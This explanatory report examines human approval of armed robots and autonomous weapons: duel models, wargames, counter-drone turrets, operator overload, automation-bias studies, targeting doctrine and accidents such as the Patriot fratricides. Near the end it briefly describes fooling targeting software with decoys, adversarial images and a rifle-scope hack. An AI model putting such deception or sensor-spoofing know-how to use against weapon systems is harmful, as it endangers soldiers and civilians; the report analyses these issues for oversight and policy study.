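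Some attacks are already fast without much automation. Defense One reports that some Russian artillery crews can target a Ukrainian position within three minutes of spotting it, largely because of reconnaissance drones. Removing a 3-second approval step from a three-minute attack would shorten it by less than 2 percent.

### A duel between two robot guns

The case for removing human approval is strongest when two weapons can hit each other immediately. In a simple example, two identical robot guns, A and B, come into view of each other at the same moment. Once cleared to fire, each takes a random time, averaging 4 seconds, to disable the other. B is cleared immediately, but A has to wait 3 seconds for a person's approval.

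For the first 3 seconds, only B can shoot. The calculation assumes that the time to disable follows an exponential distribution, which means that a gun's chance of success in the next instant is the same however long it has been firing. The probability that B has not disabled A after 3 seconds is therefore e^(-3/4), or about 0.47. In slightly more than half of fights, A is disabled before it has permission to fire.

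If A survives the 3 seconds in which only B is firing, each gun then has a 1/2 chance of winning, because B's earlier misses don't make its later shots more likely to hit. A survives the wait with probability e^(-3/4), so its overall chance of winning is e^(-3/4) × 1/2, or about 0.24, and B's is about 0.76.

If neither gun waits, each wins half the time. The same is true if both wait 3 seconds, because the fight just starts later. Requiring approval lowers A's chance of winning so much only because B doesn't require it, which gives rivals a reason to watch each other's rules.

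Operations researchers have studied such contests since the 1950s. The original model, set out in the paper *Stochastic Duels*, gives each contestant a rate of fire and a fixed chance of killing with each round. A gun that fires at random intervals averaging one second, with a one-in-four chance of disabling its target with each round, would take 4 seconds on average to disable it, as in the example. Ancker (1966), in *The Status of Developments in the Theory of Stochastic Duels*, gives a formula with the same algebra as the one used here, although his fixed delay is the projectile's flight time.

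The chance that A wins depends on how long A waits compared with the average time a gun needs to disable its opponent. The table gives this chance for several combinations of the two times, with B never waiting.

| Average time to disable the opponent | A waits 1 second | A waits 3 seconds | A waits 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 4 seconds | 39% | 24% | 4% |
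| 30 seconds | 48% | 45% | 36% |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 49% | 46% |

Even a brief wait for human approval is disastrous at close range in the open, where a burst may decide the fight in a second. The same wait barely matters if the guns are far apart or both sides are well armoured.

Better aim can make up for only part of the delay. If A were twice as effective as B once it started firing, its chance of winning would rise from 24 to 31 percent. Even if A disabled B the instant it had permission to fire, it would win only 47 percent of the time, because otherwise B would have disabled it first.

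Seeing the enemy first helps much more. If A spots B 3 seconds before B spots A and asks for approval at once, approval arrives just as B spots A, and the fight is even. With a lead of 5 seconds, A can fire unopposed for 2 seconds and wins about 70 percent of the time. Breaking Defense reports a similar pattern in past tank battles, where the crews that spotted the enemy and shot first usually survived. An army that wants to keep human approval could therefore buy better sensors, or a drone that finds the enemy from overhead before the robot comes into view, although the enemy can buy drones too.

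The example also assumes that A does nothing useful while it waits. A real turret has to turn towards its target, which it could do while the operator looks at the picture. If both turrets need 2 seconds to turn and approval takes 3, A starts firing only 1 second after B, and its chance rises to 39 percent. If A can stay behind cover until the approval arrives, it may lose nothing by waiting.

Other changes would widen the gap. If each gun always took exactly 4 seconds, A would lose every duel, even if it waited only a tenth of a second for approval, because the slower gun can win only when the times vary randomly. An operator who averages 3 seconds will also sometimes take 10, perhaps because the video freezes, and if jamming cuts the link, A never gets permission to fire.

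The model leaves out the reason for human approval, which is to avoid shooting the wrong target. It assumes that both guns are enemies, so checking before shooting can only lose time. If B might be a friendly robot or a farmer's tractor, some of the fights counted as defeats for A should never have started. The model also counts a disabled robot as the only loss. An army may be willing to lose a Droid TW, which costs less than $30,000, to avoid shooting the wrong people, but it could hardly ask the same of a soldier.

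### RAND's tabletop battles

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, studied a whole battle instead of a single exchange of fire. They changed the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame and its statistics for vehicles firing on each other. The new rules covered remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous ones, vehicles whose software gave them a better picture of their surroundings, and countermeasures such as jamming. Players then fought company-level engagements between a US force (Blue) and a Russian force (Red).

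*Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are...* (Keller, 2021) describes two wargames. Blue's robots were remotely controlled in the baseline game and fully autonomous in the AI game, which was set in the 2030s. Red had conventional armoured vehicles in both.

Compared with both the autonomous robots and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated robots had clear disadvantages that an opponent could easily exploit. A crewed tank also has a person who decides when to fire, so having a person decide cannot explain why the remote robots did worse. Their weakness more likely came from the distance between the person and the gun. Keller points out that Red could disable the robots by knocking out the crewed vehicles that controlled them, and jamming could presumably do the same more easily.

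The game therefore supports the concern about fragile links. A robot may gain far more from being able to keep fighting when its link fails than from the 3 seconds it saves while the link works. A return-home function like the one DevDroid is developing could give an army part of that benefit without letting the robot choose targets.

Players used the robots as armed scouts and often openly as bait, which suggests that the robots' survival was not the main concern. Bait has done its job once the enemy shoots at it and reveals a position, and this weakens the case for saving seconds on every shot. Keller raises the opposite worry, that armies may come to see expensive robots as too valuable to lose.

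Two games are far too few to estimate how often either kind of force would win. The designers supplied the statistics for each exchange of fire, so any advantage in shooting was partly their assumption. Players also discussed the machines throughout and changed how they used them, so it is hard to separate the effects of the technology from those of practice. Limited reconnaissance and artillery let Red stay where it was, whereas a real defender under heavier fire might have had to move.

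Such a game can show how people might use a machine that does not exist yet and which of its weaknesses an opponent would attack first, but it cannot replace timing real operators with a real gun. Tarraf and colleagues recommend it mainly as a way for soldiers and engineers to work out together what a new system needs to do.

### Drones, gunfights and assaults

Approval time is most likely to matter in defence against drones, because the drone has to be shot before it strikes. More than ten Ukrainian units use a gun turret that detects drones, tracks them and calculates their path by itself, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*. The operator confirms each engagement by pressing a button. The turret is especially useful against drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, because jamming cannot stop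 them.

Unmanned Airspace gives the range of the turret's machine gun as up to 800 metres, depending on the target. A drone flying straight at the turret at 200 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in about 14 seconds. If an operator took 3 seconds to press the approval button, about 11 would be left to shoot, which seems tolerable. The delay matters more with small drones, which are hard to hit at 800 metres. If the gun were effective only within 200 metres, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cross that distance in about 7 seconds, and approval would take almost half of that time.

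The delay is a worse problem when several drones attack at once. Five separate approvals at 3 seconds each would take 15 seconds, longer than a 200-kilometre-an-hour drone needs to cross the full 800 metres. An operator could instead give one approval for all five, which under the US definition would still be an attack on a specific group of targets that a person had selected. The operator could also ask for permission to fire on anything in a given patch of sky for the next minute. That permission would make the turret an autonomous weapon for that minute under the same definition.

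Kyiv Post reports that Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian anti-aircraft turret, can detect, track and fire without human involvement and engage targets moving at up to 800 kilometres an hour, according to its developers. A target at that speed would cross 800 metres in 3.6 seconds, so a 3-second approval would leave 0.6 seconds to shoot. The case for full automation is weaker against the Shahed drones that the turret mostly has to stop. They fly at less than 200 kilometres an hour, and radar can often detect them well before they are in range, so an operator could approve the attack in advance.

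Even against drones, approval is not always the slowest step. The American company Picket Defense Systems designed its Inferno turret to reduce the time it takes to point a gun. The turret spins a dome of fixed barrels so that at least one should already be facing the drone, and the company says it can stop a drone in under three seconds, according to Army Recognition's *US Picket Defense's new Inferno RTC rotating turret stops a kamikaze drone* (2026). The US Army is working on accuracy instead. Barth (2026), in *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*, describes an April test in which new software helped a remote weapon station destroy small drones from a moving vehicle. The Army expects the software to reduce the number of rounds needed for each drone, but Barth gives no engagement times, so its effect on speed is unknown.

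Removing approval has a more mixed effect in gunfights on the ground. Soldiers in a firefight often show themselves for only a few seconds before taking cover again, and a gun that needs 3 seconds for approval may never get a shot at them. But the operator usually does not have to approve each burst separately. At Dobropillya, the two robots were firing on houses where Ukrainian forces already believed Russian soldiers were hiding. Once a commander had approved the attack, little approval time was left to remove. The duel with equal guns in plain view is an extreme case.

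In a slow assault, the robot spends almost all of its time travelling to the position. Crossing 2 kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes, so removing a 3-second approval at the end would shorten the operation by about 0.4 percent. The robot may face a very quick gunfight when it arrives, but by then the operators have had 12 minutes to study the position through a drone's camera and decide what the robot may shoot at.

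Breaking Defense (2019) describes a US Army simulation in which a platoon's aerial drones found the enemy quickly but then had to wait for the slow ground robots, which gave the defenders time to prepare. By the second or third run with all the new systems, the players had learned to combine the air and ground robots in a single assault. Captain Philip Belanger, who led the platoon, said that over repeated runs they had added more control measures and kept a human more involved. He wondered whether a newly commissioned lieutenant, who would normally lead a platoon, had the experience to coordinate so many machines.

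## How much control does a human operator keep?

The lieutenant in Belanger's question would have had to direct several robots while leading a platoon. A rule that a person must approve every attack doesn't guarantee that this person has time to think or a working radio link. Armies have too few operators, and each may have to watch more machines than one person can follow. Enemy jamming can also cut operators off from their robots.

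### Jammed links

If a robot gun needs an operator's permission to fire, the enemy can stop it from firing by jamming its radio link. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" argues that large-scale use of ground robots will remain limited until developers solve this problem. Bad weather can also break a radio link, as RAND notes, so the problem would remain even without jamming.

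The alternative to relays and backup radios is to let the machine do more by itself. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of successfully engaging its target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit that needed five to ten drones for one success would then need only one or two. Part of the gain comes from making up for unskilled pilots, and the strikes are not very precise.

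Navigation differs from choosing a target, though. As with the Switchblade, a pilot can choose a truck while the link still works and leave the rest to the drone. The impressive figures for autonomous navigation are therefore a weak argument for letting a machine decide whom to attack.

Designers still have to decide what an armed robot does when it loses contact with its operator. It could hold its fire, drive home, finish an attack the operator has already approved, or start choosing targets itself. Finishing an approved attack preserves the human decision, but the information behind that decision becomes more outdated as time passes. A targeted truck, for example, may have stopped beside a clinic since the operator last saw it. Holding fire is the safest choice for bystanders, but it also gives the enemy the most reason to jam the connection.

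At least one Ukrainian team has reportedly let drones attack without operator control. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* repeats an account that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, gave to New Scientist. About two years earlier, he said, ten drones flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator, programmed to attack whatever they detected. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. The account is more specific than the reports about the Kargu-2 in Libya, but it comes from one man in the defence industry, and without a video link nobody could have watched the drones select their targets.

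According to the same article, current Ukrainian defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. The article also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how far those rules apply beyond air defence.

### Too few operators

CSIS counts three to six people per attack drone, so a hundred drones attacking at once would need 300 to 600 people. CSIS concludes that only software can solve this staffing problem.

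In each crew, only the commander decides whether to attack. If software flew the drone and watched the sensors, the crew would be much smaller and the commander could still approve every strike. A shortage of operators is therefore a good reason to automate flying but not approval, at least while each commander handles one drone at a time.

Operators can give each target less scrutiny if the army uses the staff it has saved to run more machines. The US Army's use of Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, suggests how far this could go. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a corps using Maven performed about as well with twenty people as a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand. If the twenty handled as many targets as the two thousand, each of them had a hundred times as many. This comparison overstates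 the loss of scrutiny because many of the two thousand were support staff who never judged a target, though some of those staff probably caught mistakes.

### How many guns can one person watch?

Suppose each robot gun raises an alert every two minutes and a proper check takes 15 seconds. The operator has to look at the picture, compare it with other units' reports and decide. The three-second approval time in the duel between two robot guns would be enough only if the operator was already watching the target.

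If each gun sends an alert every two minutes and each alert takes 15 seconds to check properly, eight guns occupy one operator completely. With twelve guns, an alert arrives every 10 seconds on average. The operator can either shorten each check to 10 seconds or check eight of every twelve alerts properly and leave four unanswered.

Eight is too many in practice, because alerts can arrive while the operator is still busy with an earlier one. If alerts arrive at random and proper checks take up a share *r* of the operator's time, queueing theory gives an average wait of 15 × *r* / (2 × (1 − *r*)) seconds before a check begins.

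| Guns per operator | Share of time needed for proper checks | Average wait before a check begins | Time available per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 7.5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 75% | 22.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 7 | 88% | 52.5 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 8 | 100% | keeps growing | 15 seconds |
| 12 | 150% | keeps growing | 10 seconds |

With six guns, the operator answers an alert 37.5 seconds after it appears, on average, despite being idle a quarter of the time. In the duel example, a 10-second wait cut a gun's chance of winning to 4 percent. Most of the delay that makes human approval look too slow may therefore come from alerts waiting in the queue, which an army could shorten by training more operators.

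Waits would be longer than average in a real attack, because many guns would raise alerts at once. If all eight did so together, the operator wouldn't start checking the last alert for 105 seconds. Software could help by merging alerts about the same target or by hiding doubtful ones. But hiding alerts would also give the software control over which targets the operator sees, and the operator couldn't correct its mistakes without seeing the hidden alerts.

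The numbers in the example are invented, and researchers have no fixed limit to replace them. They call the number of robots that one person can adequately supervise "fan-out". According to *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), fan-out varies so much with the task, the robots and the controls that a universal figure is impractical. An older experiment, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that one experienced operator could monitor the technical condition of up to 15 drones with the right displays and automation. Operators also have to manage missions and cameras, which the researchers studied separately, but neither task involves deciding whether to shoot.

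Hunt and colleagues also tested what happens when the number of machines changes. Their 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of a moving swarm in which one drone vanished, then tried to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. In the second study, with 18 of the participants, changes of eight or more did affect accuracy, and people did worse just after the swarm had grown. Some described feeling panicked. The sample is small, and spotting a missing dot is very different from judging a target, but the result suggests a risk in battle, where an operator may suddenly have to take over the guns of a colleague who has been hit.

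### Formal approval and late vetoes

Approval becomes a formality when the operator would accept almost anything the software proposed. A low refusal rate doesn't prove this, since the software's proposals may usually be right. An army could find out by slipping false targets into exercises and counting how many its operators reject, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons.

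A lack of independent information can weaken an operator's control as much as a lack of time. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent sixteen hours studying the target. The legal officer gets 30 seconds. The commander can ask whether everyone followed the procedure but can hardly find out whether they reached the right conclusion.

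The best-known real case is disputed. In 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported on Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants in Gaza. Staff reportedly approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the outlets' figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, and point instead to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If the claim was right, operators might have had time to see whether a camera showed a tank, but they could not have examined why a database had linked a particular man to an armed group.

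Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He argues that it changes nothing even when an operator disagrees with the machine and is right. That seems too strong, since an operator who refuses a mistaken attack may save somebody's life. But the incentives do favour agreement, because everyone will notice if an operator spares an enemy who then kills three soldiers, while people may never learn that an operator spared a farmer the machine had mistaken for an enemy.

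An operator who can only veto an attack has less control than one who must approve it, and the difference is often larger than it seems. Suppose that a robot gun signals a target and fires 2 seconds later unless the operator stops it. If the operator needs 3 seconds to look and react, and the radio link adds half a second, the order to stop arrives 1.5 seconds after the first shot and can prevent only the next burst. A veto gives the operator much more control over a loitering munition that circles for a minute before it dives.

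Overload and jamming also have opposite effects depending on whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. If the operator of twelve guns misses four alerts, those four guns hold fire under the approval rule but attack under the veto rule. When jamming cuts the link, a gun that needs approval can't fire, while a gun under veto becomes fully autonomous unless its designers have programmed it to stop. Moving the operator from in the loop (approval) to on the loop (veto) therefore removes the protection in the conditions in which people make the most mistakes.

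### Experiments on automation bias

Even with enough time and information, people would not keep control if they accepted all of a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to such advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice described as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had undergone extensive testing.

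People who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But the study measured how often people switched answers, which includes switching to correct advice, as a good operator should. Participants also got only about 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and someone guessing has good reason to listen to almost any adviser. The curve therefore shows who relies on AI, but it is much weaker evidence of who relies on it too much.

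Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the mistake itself. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent, including rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source had been extensively tested, while testing made little difference to the civilians.

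This is encouraging, but the cadets' result rests on only 20 mistakes. West Point also selects its students, so their training may not explain the difference. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had given many people first-hand experience of AI errors. The experiment also tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether a cadet would miss a target, or a civilian beside it, because the software had failed to point it out.

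*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) gives a much darker picture. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile.

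Although the robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, they reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time when it disagreed with them in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 percent of the time in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second.

The gap between these rates and the cadets' 8.3 percent is smaller than it looks. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas the West Point figures also include cases where the wrong advice matched a cadet's own wrong answer, so the cadet had nothing to switch. The tasks also differed, because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and never learned whether the robot had been right. Those who gave in had been less sure of their first answer. The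 most likely lesson is that people resist bad advice when they can check it themselves, though no single experiment tested both conditions.

If so, an operator needs a clear picture of the target more than another warning about overconfidence. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, which reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. The Cove proposes that a second officer approve certain strikes, and that the operator read out where the software's data came from. Such measures take time. If they lengthened each check from 15 to 25 seconds, one operator could handle fewer than five guns instead of eight.

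### Distrust of correct advice

People can also err by trusting a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Human control over the final decision to fire therefore made the outcome worse.

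The rates of such distrust, or aversion, reported from their experiment are almost certainly far too high, at 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. The algorithm was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, and the researchers counted 229 cases of aversion. For that count to be right, cadets would have had to reject correct advice nearly nine times out of ten. Since they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, most of the 229 must be cases in which the algorithm confirmed a correct answer and the cadet sensibly kept it. The study's comparison between overtrust and distrust is therefore of little use.

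None of these experiments can supply an error rate for a real gun crew. The participants were not under fire, had not been staring at a screen for six hours, had no commander waiting for an answer and had never used the software before. A real operator can often zoom in, ask a drone crew for another angle or wait. Danger might make people more careful, or it might make them more willing to accept any answer. Long experience could also either reduce or increase errors. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people wrongly trust automation more often when it is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator with eight guns would see 240 alerts an hour. If 1 percent were wrong, there would be two or three dangerous alerts among more than 230 good ones.

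### The American doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon has begun to plan for a smaller human role. In April 2026, it approved but did not publish a revised targeting doctrine that foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor. According to the Bloomberg report on NDTV, the doctrine describes this as a step beyond current systems, in which a person initiates actions. The doctrine also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may "require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

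The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine if the Pentagon is describing the present and the doctrine describes the future. The statement does not specify which decisions count as critical. The official who made it also said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which can be true only if "AI" excludes older automated systems such as the Phalanx.

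The doctrine covers targeting in general, from missile strikes to air campaigns, and does not require autonomous guns on infantry robots. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It is best read as a sign of where military planners expect to go. If they get there, operators will more often have the power to veto than to approve, with all the problems of late vetoes.

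### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment"

Governments disagree about how much of a role people must keep, and much of the dispute is over wording. Supporters of "meaningful human control" generally want a person who understands the weapon, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and can limit or stop the attack in time. An operator who has 10 seconds for each alert would struggle to meet that standard. In September 2025, 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to The Cove. Many campaigners for a treaty also support the phrase.

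The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", from its own directive. The Department of Defense also requires realistic testing, training and established procedures. The judgment can therefore come from the people who test a weapon and decide where to send it, as well as from the operator watching the screen. Ten seconds for the operator to decide might be appropriate against drones over an empty field but not in a town.

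That flexibility is sensible for weapons as different as a ship's gun and an infantry robot. It also makes the standard hard to break, because the military that uses the weapon decides what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the latest version of the directive for failing to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 was due by early September. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A later administration would find a law harder to drop than a directive, but the wording would be equally flexible.

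Allies fall somewhere in between. NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" in another, so the phrases are less opposed than they appear in diplomatic debate. Australia did not join the 42 states and has not yet published its own standard. The Cove warns that Australian commanders in practice follow whichever standard an ally has built into the targeting software.

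### Control before activation

Defenders of autonomous weapons reasonably argue that a commander who carefully chooses where a weapon will operate, for how long and against what kind of target is also exercising control, and may do so better than a tired operator with 10 seconds to decide. Under the revised US doctrine, commanders are responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A robot that may fire only at armoured vehicles, on one stretch of road, for one hour, can do far less unexpected harm than a remotely controlled gun in a crowded street.

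How much control a commander keeps depends on how long their picture of the area stays accurate. Suppose civilian vehicles stray onto the road at random, on average once every 50 hours. The chance that at least one appears is about 2 percent during a one-hour activation and 38 percent over a whole day. A commander who switches the robot on for a day therefore has much less control over the result than one who switches it on for an hour, even though both have made the same kind of decision.

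The type of target matters just as much. Radar transmitters and tanks are fairly easy to recognise, but soldiers on foot are much harder, because a man who was a lawful target when the commander activated the weapon may have dropped his rifle and raised his hands by the time it finds him. Australian researchers have proposed that autonomous weapons should at least recognise protected objects and signals of surrender. This would help if it worked reliably, but an exhausted or wounded soldier may not make a signal that software recognises. Holding the commander responsible doesn't solve the problem either, since a commander can be answerable for an event that nobody could have foreseen.

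An army can set limits in advance and also have an operator approve each attack. Tight limits would make the operator's work easier. If the robots could react only to vehicles on a particular road, each might raise an alert every ten minutes instead of every two. An operator who spent three-quarters of their time on 15-second checks could then handle thirty robots instead of six.

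## How do these systems fail, and can one error spread?

A robot permitted to fire only at military vehicles on one road can still mistake a milk tanker for an army fuel truck, and if thirty robots run the same software, they may all make that mistake. Armed robots can also fail because a part breaks, a programmer makes an error in the code, or parts that each work properly interact in a way nobody expected. An enemy can also deceive the sensors or break into the software. Accidents often combine several of these failures, but they need different remedies.

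### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Between 22 and 24 March (accounts differ on the date), a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen.

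The Patriot battery's computer had classified the Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The Register (2004) reported that the British inquiry found no single cause. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly had failed, and the Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were wide enough to include a jet. A person still had to approve the launch, and Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes how the operator accepted the computer's classification and authorised the shot.

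American investigators found no negligence, concluding that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A later Army investigation criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". Both findings can be right, because a crew that follows its training is not negligent even if the training teaches too much trust in the system.

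On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By then crews were keeping their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. The computer displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but it was in automatic mode, so this allowed it to fire. The battery launched a missile, which hit the fighter for reasons investigators could not establish. Scharre counts this as a case with a human in the loop, but the operator probably did not realise changing the setting would launch a missile.

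A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery. The attack destroyed the radar but killed nobody.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and stopped at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The software and training suited a heavy missile attack, and the board recommended giving operators more control. It also blamed poor data links between air-defence systems and an identification system that had already performed badly in many exercises.

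Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The board estimated that the batteries also had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per opportunity was tiny. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that a system that confused aircraft with missiles needed much stricter rules about when to fire, since the coalition controlled the skies and almost any aircraft had to be friendly.

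### A broken gun and colliding boats

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun at a South African army training ground swung 90 degrees to the left and fired explosive shells, killing nine soldiers and injuring fifteen. Technicians had just finished repairing it. The gun was one of eight standing in a row, 20 metres apart, so the swing would have pointed it at the others on that side. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht (2008) says in *Software acquitted* that the gun fired eight shells in two seconds. Either way, the burst was too short for anyone to intervene.

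The board of inquiry and the police both ruled out a software fault in the accident, though it became known as the work of a "robot cannon". A connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turned the gun had broken. Richard Young, a defence computing specialist, told Engelbrecht that the gun apparently lacked end-stops to keep it from swinging outside a safe arc. If he was right, a simple safety device could have prevented the deaths without any change to the code.

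Other guns had the same fault. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the inquiry found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of that type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Machines can therefore share a fault even if they are not networked. But pins usually wear out at different times, while a faulty software update can reach every gun on the same day.

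Well-documented accidents with armed ground robots are hard to find, perhaps because people still make nearly all the decisions to fire. Autonomous boats offer some recent evidence. In August 2025 Reuters described a US Navy test off California in which one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix its software, a boat from a rival manufacturer struck it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, another autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water, though he survived.

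An anonymous person with direct knowledge of the tests blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, but did not explain why. An armed robot that takes its targets from an orchestration layer could have similar breakdowns if one company builds the robot and another writes the software that directs it.

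### Intruders and deceptive targets

In 2015 the security researchers Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger showed that an intruder could use a TrackingPoint rifle's wireless connection to make shots miss the intended target or to disable the gun (Fortune, 2015). They could not make it fire by itself because a person still had to pull the trigger, according to Guns & Ammo. John McHale, TrackingPoint's founder, replied that the shooter was also responsible for pointing the rifle in a safe direction, whether or not someone had hacked it.

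That defence is reasonable for a rifle in somebody's hands. On a remotely operated robot, electronic commands both aim and fire the gun, so a successful intruder might be able to fire it as well as spoil its aim. The TrackingPoint demonstration shows that adding a computer and a wireless connection to a gun can create a weakness that an ordinary gun lacks. It does not prove that anyone could take over a military robot, which may have much better protection than a hunting scope.

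An enemy can also deceive a weapon without breaking into it. Decoys and false signals may make it detect a target that isn't there, and an enemy who knows how a robot reacts can provoke that reaction when it suits them. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition software identified patterns that looked like static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. People fall for decoys too, but they have some idea of what will fool another person and find it much harder to guess what will fool the software.

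Enemies might want to cause an accident for political reasons. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego's office (2026) warns that they could manipulate hastily fielded American weapons into harming allied soldiers or civilians, so that the host country restricts US access to its bases. The letter gives no example, but the incentive is plausible.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresees. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part reaches the next so quickly that people have little time to stop it. By "normal", Perrow meant that accidents in such systems are inevitable, though not necessarily frequent, even if competent people run them carefully.

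The standard example is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open, and its warning light also failed.

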